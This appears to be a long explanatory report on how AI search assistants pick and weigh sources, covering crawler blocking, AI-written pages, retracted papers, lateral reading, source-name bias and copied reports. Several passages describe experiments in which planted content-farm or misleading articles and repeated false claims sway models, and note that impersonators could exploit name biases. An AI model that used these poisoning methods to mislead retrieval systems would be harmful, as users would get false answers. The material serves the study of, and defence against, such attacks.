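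Of almost 100 top British and American news sites, 71% now block at least one bot used for live searches, according to *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the share blocking each bot ranges from 66% for Claude-Web to 17% for Perplexity-User, with OAI-SearchBot at 49%. Blocking doesn't correspond neatly to quality among these sites. The BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press blocked every bot in the analysis, but so did the Daily Mail, which Wikipedia's editors have deprecated as a source. The Independent, Politico, Fox News and GB News allowed them all.

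Publishers may still change their minds about blocking AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that visits to large publishers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they blocked AI crawlers, compared with publishers that hadn't. Some had unblocked them by 2024. Others have become stricter. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that by June 2026 Reuters and Time were blocking all AI bots except those on an approved list.

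### Licences and paywalls

The BBC's case shows how much these arrangements can matter. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, although it is the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet. Perplexity cited it for 36% of questions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 61 of the questions and used the BBC in 52.5% of those.

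OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News that don't want ChatGPT to use their content (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*), so the BBC's absence doesn't reflect a judgement that it is unreliable. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, notes that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Google lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini, but to keep them out of AI Overviews they must also leave ordinary Google search, which few can afford to do.

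IPPR found that the Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The deal is a plausible reason, but the Guardian is also free to read and was Gemini's most common source, so IPPR's figures can't isolate the deal's effect. Other deals affect access more visibly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that papers including The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked rival ones, so two assistants with identical standards would see different newspapers.

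A licence is a commercial agreement and is little evidence of accuracy. According to Pachal (2026) in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, large licensing deals seem to be slowing, while some AI companies are starting to pay publishers when their work appears in answers. Payment by use could reward good reporting, but it would also give AI companies a reason to prefer free sources.

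Paywalls keep less reporting from assistants than one might expect. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four companies' cheaper models, with web search on, about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. The answers included the article's distinctive reporting, such as particular events, people and findings, for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. The models had usually found the same story free elsewhere, although some cited paywalled addresses directly and reproduced long passages.

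When the original report of a widely covered story is behind a paywall, the assistant often has to judge someone else's rewrite, which may omit the documents or interviews the story was based on. If only one outlet has the story, there may be no free version.

### AI-written pages in the pool

AI models wrote some of the pages that do get through. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 3,056 of these, or about 16%, as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

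The overall figure is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 new AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. That error rate is correct only if all 105 were AI-written.

An AI-written page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and their authors may only have used AI to improve their English. But 97% of the flagged pages came from sites outside the 25 most cited, and many of those sites are probably too obscure for anyone to have rated. The audit covered only cited pages, so it can't show how many AI-written pages the engines retrieved but didn't cite.

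Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what would happen if such pages became more common. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 new articles per question by combining material from those results, as a content farm might. The researchers added the articles one at a time until they made up two thirds of the pool. In a second experiment, they added misleading articles, which the model had written without the Google results before swapping in false names and figures.

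Two rankers ordered the pages. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a page's words match the query, giving rare words more weight. The other was a language model.

| Added articles | Ranker | Share of top ten when half the pool is AI-written | Share of top ten at two thirds | Share of citations at two thirds | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-farm style | BM25 | 68% | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
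| Content-farm style | Language model | 76% | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 24% | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

The AI-written content-farm articles took around 80% of the top ten places at the end, when a ranker with no preference would have given them about 67%. Accuracy barely changed, and the articles were correct more often than the Google results, by 67% to 52%, according to the model that graded them. But the 20 articles added little evidence to the original ten, so a mistake shared by the originals could fill most of the top results, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal that risk.

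The misleading articles did much worse, which is encouraging, but the language model may have ranked them low because they matched the question poorly rather than because they were false. The content-farm articles included keywords from the Google results, whereas the model wrote the misleading ones from scratch. Misleading articles based on the real ones might do better.

### Unpublished results and retracted papers

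Restricting a search to scientific papers keeps out most content farms, but the scientific record has gaps of its own. Researchers often don't publish null results, meaning studies that find no effect. Chauhan measures the resulting distortion as a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share that are true or hold up when tested again.

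Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful. When a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% of the results replicated, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These estimates are rough and come from fields with unusually well-documented replication problems. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the first result was wrong.

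Selective publication can greatly distort the evidence even if every paper is honest. In one social science study that Chauhan cites, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of herbal extracts, and 30 find an effect. If 60% of those are published but only 20% of the other 70 are, the literature will contain 18 positive trials and 14 null ones. An assistant that read all 32 would find that 56% were positive, compared with 30% of the trials actually run.

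Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. Early papers make a coherent case for it, but a large replication in 2016 found little support. An assistant that retrieved only the early papers could recommend a programme based on the theory without inventing or misquoting anything.

Chauhan also argues that AI systems can magnify the gap when they retrieve papers, summarise them and grade the results. This claim is more convincing than the paper's main estimate of the size of the effect, which multiplies a factor for each stage (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to get about 2.18. Nobody has measured these factors in a working system, and with 1.1 at each stage the product is only 1.33.

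A paper can keep circulating after it has been retracted. In one experiment described by Chauhan, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Newer models may do better, but even a very good model can miss a retraction if the copy it retrieves carries no notice.

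Citations of retracted papers are fairly easy to reduce, because software can check papers against the records of Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, and Crossref, which registers scholarly papers. Chauhan proposes a score that starts at 1 and subtracts the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. An answer with one such citation among 20 would score 0.95. Retractions are rare enough that a system citing broadly might score 0.998 without checking anything, so the score is useful only on topics where retracted papers are common. Missing null results are harder to fix. Chauhan wants databases of failed and null studies that AI systems can search, and a public statement of what each system's collection contains.

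### Checking a pool

A user or tester can find some of what a pool is missing by searching in several ways and comparing the results. For the herbal extract, the check could go like this:

1. Run the original search two or three times and save every page it returns, including pages the answer doesn't cite. This shows how much the results vary by chance.
2. Search with opposed wordings, such as "extract lowers blood pressure trial" and "extract no effect on blood pressure trial".
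3. Repeat both searches in another language, preferably that of a country where people study or use the plant.
4. Repeat them with a second search tool that has its own index. Two products can share one search engine, in which case switching between them adds little.
5. Combine the lists, counting the journal page, the preprint and the database entry for one paper as a single source. Then count how many searches found each source, and mark those that appear only once.

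Many sources will appear only once, and that alone is no reason to distrust them. Jiang and colleagues found that nearly half the pages for a typical question turned up in just one of 20 identical runs. Different tools overlap even less. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the four engines' separate totals add up to 27,264 pages, only 998 more than the number of different pages, so at least 96% of the pages were cited by only one engine.

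A source that appears in only one search matters if it could change the answer. If rewording the search turns up the only null trial, the original search was misleading, but it probably wasn't if the new sources are just eight more shops. Appearing in every search doesn't prove quality, since a widely copied press release will easily do so.

The overlap between two tools also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

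estimated total = (sources found by A × sources found by B) ÷ sources found by both.

If one tool finds 12 relevant sources, the other finds 10 and four appear in both, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 may be missing. The method assumes that the two tools search independently. If both favour prominent pages, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

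An assistant can't find an unpublished trial by rewording its search. Clinical trial registers can help because they list many studies before the results are known, and a trial that finished years ago without a paper is a warning sign. To see which bots a news site shuts out, anyone can add "/robots.txt" to its main address. If the assistant can't access the outlet most likely to have the original reporting, it can look for other outlets that carried the story, and it should tell the user what it couldn't reach.

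## Rating a single source

Once a page has reached the assistant, five questions help it decide how far the page's origin is a reason to believe a claim.

1. Who published this? The assistant needs the person or organisation behind the page, which may not be the name at the top.
2. How could they know? A hospital can count the patients on its wards, but it can only estimate how many people are ill at home.
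3. What is their record on this kind of claim? A newspaper can be careful about elections and careless about medicine.
4. What do they gain if readers believe them? This matters most when nobody else has checked the claim.
5. What do others say about them? Critics and specialists in the same field often know things that publishers leave off their own sites.

The answers apply to one claim at a time. The herbal extract's manufacturer is a good source for the price of its capsules but a poor one for whether they work.

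Publishers usually answer the first four questions on their own sites, and a dishonest publisher can answer them convincingly. So the assistant should leave the page early and find out what others say about the publisher.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers already work this way. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Most of the historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by features such as its design and references. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to search for the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the tabs open side by side.

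In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, had perhaps 200 to 500. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. In under two minutes he had learned about the split and realised that the article's advice not to single out any group was probably directed against programmes that protect gay pupils. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians equivocated, and 60% of the students chose the College.

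Seven historians commented on the references in the College's article, and several trusted the article more because it cited real journals. That is a weak reason to trust an article, since a misleading one can cite real journals too.

Another task used minimumwage.com, a site run by the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both, but neither site mentions the firm. Every fact-checker traced the site to the firm, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40% of the students also did, but they took about twice as long.

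This was a small study, and its tasks suited lateral reading because they mainly required finding out who was behind a site. Lateral reading would help less with a careless article from an honest publisher. It also takes some skill at searching. One historian opened a new tab but searched for little more than the site's name, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. An assistant that searches only for the extract manufacturer's name will probably have the same problem. It should exclude the manufacturer's own site from the search and add words such as "lawsuit" or "funded by".

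Other researchers have tested whether people can learn to check sources. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess credibility. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading did best of the four approaches they compared. But results varied so much that they would expect a new study to find anything from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 1.17. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomised study of 2,666 adults in Germany, found small gains. Two weeks later every group had improved, and people taught lateral reading no longer did clearly better than the control group.

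These results partly reflect whether people keep up a habit. That should matter less for an assistant, because a developer can instruct it to check the publisher every time. But all these studies tested people, so they can't show how well an assistant would check.

Many teachers use checklists instead. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with one such checklist, the CRAAP test, which has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Such lists encourage close reading of the page, and a language model can easily write a page that passes. The five questions above would have the same weakness if the assistant answered them using only the page.

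Leaving the page to check a claim can also backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online to check false news raised people's belief in it by about 20%. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. An assistant could make the same mistake if the outlets that debunked a story block its crawler and the sites that repeated the story don't. If it finds only sites that repeat the claim, it should treat the claim as unchecked.

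### Rating the regulator's notice and the forum thread

Here is how the questions might work for two of the ten invented pages about the herbal extract.

| Question | Regulator's notice (page 1) | Forum thread (page 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | A government agency, if the web address really is the agency's | Strangers, probably under invented names |
| How could they know? | The agency itself decides which products to approve | They felt the dizziness but can't tell what caused it |
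| What is their record? | Very good on its own approvals, though an old notice may be out of date | Nothing to check except their earlier posts |
| What do they gain? | Little from a false notice | Probably nothing, unless one of them works for a rival seller |
| What do others say? | Other agencies may have issued similar warnings | Nothing about the posters, but a database of suspected side effects may list the same symptoms |

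The notice is close to conclusive on whether any seller has approval to market the extract for high blood pressure. It is much weaker evidence on whether the extract works, because there may be no approval only because nobody applied. An assistant that gave the whole notice one high rating could cite it as proof that the extract doesn't work.

The extract may not have caused the forum posters' dizziness, because many people who try such extracts also take blood pressure medicine, which can cause dizziness by itself. But dizziness and fainting would also be expected if the extract lowered blood pressure too far. Lateral reading is of little use on anonymous posters, so the assistant should investigate the claim instead, first checking whether the trial on page 2 recorded any side effects. If it finds nothing, it can still mention the posts as unconfirmed reports.

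### How models react to a source's name

Models don't reliably rate sources this way unprompted. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave GPT-4, an early Claude model and three open models contentious questions, each with two conflicting passages from real web pages, and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral either made no difference or made it less convincing, but a line at the top saying the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing. Some of the Stanford students were also swayed by relevance, choosing the College because its article said more about bullying. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, so their study couldn't show whether a page's publisher affects models' answers.

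Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, directly tested the effect of a source's name. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same meaning but different sources attached, and asked which was better (for news, which story had higher journalistic standards). They controlled for order, so if only content mattered, each name would have won about half the time. Instead, several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources over others. The models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which sources were better.

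Some of the models' preferences were sensible. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons on health papers and only 19% on computer vision papers. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Others were harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

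Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They were much less consistent about age, and often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age in years or the year it was established. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X, but it favoured outlets with more followers when choosing between stories. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to find out which ones it will use.

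The models also failed to recognise some sources under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit such weaknesses by choosing names that resemble a trusted outlet's.

For a more realistic test, they used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Each model saw one article of each kind and chose one. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted noticeably towards articles now labelled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet, even if those articles had a right-leaning perspective. A study of only the original choices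 could have concluded that the models preferred left-leaning arguments, when much of the effect came from the outlets' names.

Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. But prompts worked well in a test with Amazon sellers, where telling GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. It seems easier to make a model pay attention to something than to make it ignore something.

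### Source preference in real searches

Khan and colleagues mostly tested small models from 2024 and 2025, and they supplied the items themselves. In a real search, sources offer different items, so a model might choose one shop more often only because its products fit the request better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found a way to separate preference for a source from preference for what it offers. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model wrote its own search query, received up to ten live results and selected as many as it liked. It saw only titles, snippets and web addresses, and couldn't open a page.

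Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then paired results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sources. To remove the effect of position, they showed each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in each position and they could compare how two results did in the same one.

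A simple average of these comparisons would flatter a source that mostly faced unpopular ones. The researchers instead gave each source a rating that allows for its opponents, much as chess ratings do, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model. The rating is written β, and the average source has a β of 0. When a result from some source meets one from an average source, there are three possible outcomes, with these relative weights:

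- the model selects only the first result: e^β
- it selects only the second: 1
- it selects both or neither: ν × e^(β/2), where ν reflects how common such ties are

The preference score is the probability of the first outcome minus the probability of the second:

preference score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2)).

If β is 0.4 and ν is 2 (invented values), the weights are about 1.49, 1 and 2.44, which give probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The score is 0.10, so the model selects this source's results 10 percentage points more often than an average source's, even though both meet the same requirements.

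All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each of the three areas. In searches for papers, the research archive arXiv scored +16 to +34 points, depending on the model, and the blogging site Medium scored −26 to −5. Ten models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. Reddit scored 13 to 51 points below average with every model in all three areas. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

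Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one result met all the requirements that the other met plus one more. In cases where the model selected only one of the two, it selected the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and areas) when that result came from a preferred source and the better one came from a dispreferred source. It selected the worse result 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either source.

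The 68% covers only one kind of pair, so it doesn't mean that models gave users something worse in two thirds of all searches. The "worse" result may also not have been worse. The judge credited a requirement only if the title or snippet showed that the result met it, so a hotel with a pool would fail on that point if neither mentioned the pool. But the same limits apply to the reverse case, so they can't easily explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

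Two further tests showed that a source's identity itself affects the models' choices. In the first, 11 of the models saw the same lists with web addresses and source names hidden. Restoring the addresses and names raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavored sources by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

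In the second test, the models chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. The researchers then swapped the web addresses and changed nothing else in the text. Every model chose a result more often when it had the preferred address. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels, although three of the hotel increases were not statistically clear. Part of this effect may be sensible, because a YouTube address suggests a video and the user wanted something to buy. That explanation works less well for Expedia and Booking.com, since people book hotels on both.

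Training may be one cause of these preferences. Song and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train three small models to choose the better of two products. This method shows a model a good and a bad response and makes the good one more likely. They labelled the products with invented shop names such as Kelto and Varnis. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it had the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they chose it about 50% of the time.

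The training examples always rewarded the better product rather than the shop's name itself, but the models still learned to use the name as a shortcut. This shows how a source preference can arise, but not that the preferences in commercial models arose this way.

The same method can also reduce a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. Amazon had the better product in half of the training pairs, and after training the models chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

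Song and colleagues tried three quicker remedies on five models, in searches where the results often didn't show a price. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the preferred shop.

| Model | No remedy | Both results show the same price | Told that the web address has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
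| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Telling the models that the address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference, much as Khan and colleagues' instruction to ignore sources had failed. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap worked better, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false. Showing the price avoids this problem, and it helped every model, though it helped Qwen3.5-27B only slightly. An assistant that can open pages could often find the missing price.

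### When preferring a known source is reasonable

Preferring a known source can be reasonable. Song and colleagues found that, among the sources that appeared most often, the ones models preferred also tended to meet more of users' requirements. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. When a model has no other information about two results, choosing the one from the source with the better average would often work well.

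Suppose a user wants a T-shirt for under $50, and 90% of the T-shirts at shop A cost less than that, compared with 60% at shop B. If neither shop's listing shows a price, A is the better bet. One agent in Song and colleagues' records reasoned this way when it chose a Walmart listing because of "typical Walmart pricing". If B's listing shows $40 and A's shows no price, B is the better choice on price, because A's shirt still has a 10% chance of being too expensive. If both listings show $40, the shops' usual prices no longer matter.

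Likewise, the more an assistant can check a factual claim, the less weight it should give the source's name. A preference that persists when the relevant facts are visible is probably bias. The four larger drops in the "same price" column therefore suggest that the models had partly been guessing at prices. The remaining preference could be bias, but it could also reflect things the results still didn't show, such as how easily a customer can return the shirt.

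The AllSides results are harder to judge. A reader usually can't verify a news report, so it makes some sense to consider who published it. But Khan and colleagues sorted outlets by political leaning and didn't measure their accuracy, so their results can't show whether the models were responding to the outlets' reliability or their politics. The researchers take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. When two outlets carry the same story, as in their first experiments, choosing one over the other can't make the answer more accurate and mainly affects which outlet gets cited.

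Some preferences are clearly unreasonable because they depend on details that don't affect reliability, such as whether an outlet is described by its founding year or its age. Disagreement between models is also a warning sign. For example, GPT-5.4-nano avoided eBay while five other models preferred it, and they can't all be right about how well it serves the same shoppers. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models may have learned the same prejudice from similar training data. Users of different assistants would then see the same favoured sources.

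A reason to prefer a source should also be specific to the claim. Models were right to favour the New England Journal of Medicine for health papers and to drop it for computer vision. Avoiding Reddit makes sense when someone wants a research paper, but less sense when they ask about side effects. Song and colleagues didn't test questions of that kind, but an assistant that carried the habit over could reject the forum thread about the herbal extract based on its web address and miss the report of fainting. If the assistant can open pages, it should use the source's name to decide what needs checking, and read the thread before deciding how much weight to give it.

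## Checking whether agreeing sources are independent

An assistant can rate each source accurately and still misjudge how much support they provide together. Eight of the ten invented pages about the herbal extract favour it, but the strength of that support depends on where the eight got their claims.

An evidence root is the original observation, study or statement from which one or more pages take a claim. The trial in 90 patients is the root of page 2 and page 3, which is a news report about the trial. The manufacturer's press release is the root of pages 4 to 7. Page 9 is a separate trial, since retracted, and page 10 has no references, so its root is unknown. The eight pages therefore have at most four roots. In the press release, the manufacturer promises a large fall in blood pressure. Only the retracted trial found one, so the manufacturer may have taken the claim from there. If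 so, the pages have at most three roots, and five of the eight depend on the retracted trial.

False corroboration means counting several pages as independent support when they all trace back to the same evidence. It can happen without dishonesty, because websites routinely repeat each other. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give two examples in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

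### What four agreeing pages are worth

Suppose that, before reading pages 4 to 7, the assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the extract causes a large fall in blood pressure. Suppose also that a page of this kind would contain the claim with a probability of 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false. (These figures are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so such a page is twice as likely to contain the claim if the claim is true as if it is false.

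The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds start at 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and are multiplied by each page's likelihood ratio. Dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds gives the probability that the claim is true.

If the four pages are independent:

- odds = 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4
- probability = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80

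If pages 5 to 7 are pure copies of page 4, they are certain to agree with it either way, like the followers of Goldman's guru, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1:

- odds = 0.25 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.5
- probability = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

Often the assistant won't know which pages are copies. Suppose each later page has an even chance of being a copy of page 4 and is otherwise independent. The probability that it agrees with page 4 is then:

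- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Each later page has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.286, and there are three of them:

- odds = 0.25 × 2 × 1.286 × 1.286 × 1.286 ≈ 1.063
- probability = 1.063 ÷ 2.063 ≈ 0.52

This is lower than 0.57, the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.33, because agreement is a sign of copying. The result also depends on how the copying happens. If there is a 50% chance that all three later pages are copies and a 50% chance that none are, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³), or about 1.42, and the final probability is only 0.42.

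In the example, all four pages reword one press release, so 0.33 is the right figure. Even that is on the high side, because a manufacturer has a reason to promise a large fall whether or not the extract works. If the manufacturer was equally likely to issue the press release either way, the release's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2.

An assistant can't always tell from the text whether two agreeing reports are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for a claim that starts with an even chance of being true and two sources that are each right 70% of the time. If the second report copies the first, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The reports look identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only their text will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one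 of them. Similar wording is still a useful clue, but the assistant also needs evidence of where each report came from, such as agency credits, dates and links.

### Several readings of one source

It would also be a mistake to count every group of pages with a shared root as exactly one page. If three specialists each summarise the trial on page 2, one may catch something the others missed. Their reading errors partly cancel out, but an error in the trial itself affects all three summaries. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bara shows how many independent reports a set of m reports from one root is worth:

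effective number = m ÷ (1 + ρ × (m − 1)),

where ρ is the share of the error in each report (measured as variance) that comes from the root. If ρ is 0.5, four reports are worth 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2.

To test this, Bara had a small language model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. One method of combining the readings treated each as separate evidence and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. When a second method allowed for the shared memo, its range contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time. With 16 readings from 16 different memos, the figure was 92.7% for both methods.

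Bara estimated ρ at 0.33, which makes 32 readings equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. But the model also tended to repeat its mistakes each time it read a memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between them. Allowing for this reduces the 32 readings to about 1.2 independent ones. A research system that has several copies of one model read the same page should therefore treat their agreement as little better than a single reading.

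### How models react to repetition

Copying is common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They labelled a sample of the matches and found 123 real cases of shared material. News agencies accounted for 52 of these, newspapers with the same owner for 40, other syndicated content for 22 and press releases for eight.

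Schuster and colleagues tested whether such repetition can outweigh a model's preference for certain kinds of source. They used 13 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. For each question, the model saw two tables about a fictional person, building or other item. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which was right. Everything was invented, including the sources, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The researchers used 7,440 pairs and showed each in both orders, since many models favour an answer because of its position.

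They measured how far adding source labels shifted the model's choice:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources shown − probability of answer A without them.

For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without source labels, and 70% when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% accounts for how probable the model already found the answer.

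Every model preferred a fact with a named source to one without. When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both named people and social media users. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

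The researchers then set one government source against social media users and varied how the users' claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table was repeated, whether the repeat came from the same user or a second one. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had nearly as much effect as adding a second user with the table. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, although a second independent witness should add some evidence. The models were mostly responding to repeated text, so publishing the same false claim on several sites could mislead them.

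Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence their choice weakened the effect. But only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues showed Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, questions with and without a repeated table. They penalised it when its answers to the repeated version differed from the original model's answers to the unrepeated one. When they combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repetition in choices between a government source and an unattributed claim fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's ordinary preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In choices between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only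 newspapers and named people, so the reduction carried over to other kinds of source, but the researchers tested the method on only this model.

The forced choice limits what these results show about research assistants. The models had to pick one of two equally plausible facts without reasoning first, and the researchers measured the probabilities of the answer letters instead of reading written answers. A real assistant could report the disagreement or look for the registry's own record. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" in a separate test, most models rarely used it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. But that test didn't include repeated tables, so the findings on repetition all come from forced choices. The questions also had no right answer, so the results can't show how many errors repetition would cause.

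Metales and colleagues asked four models a more direct question, whether a claim was true or false. They used 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by one or more reports from invented outlets. The table shows how many the models accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
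| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

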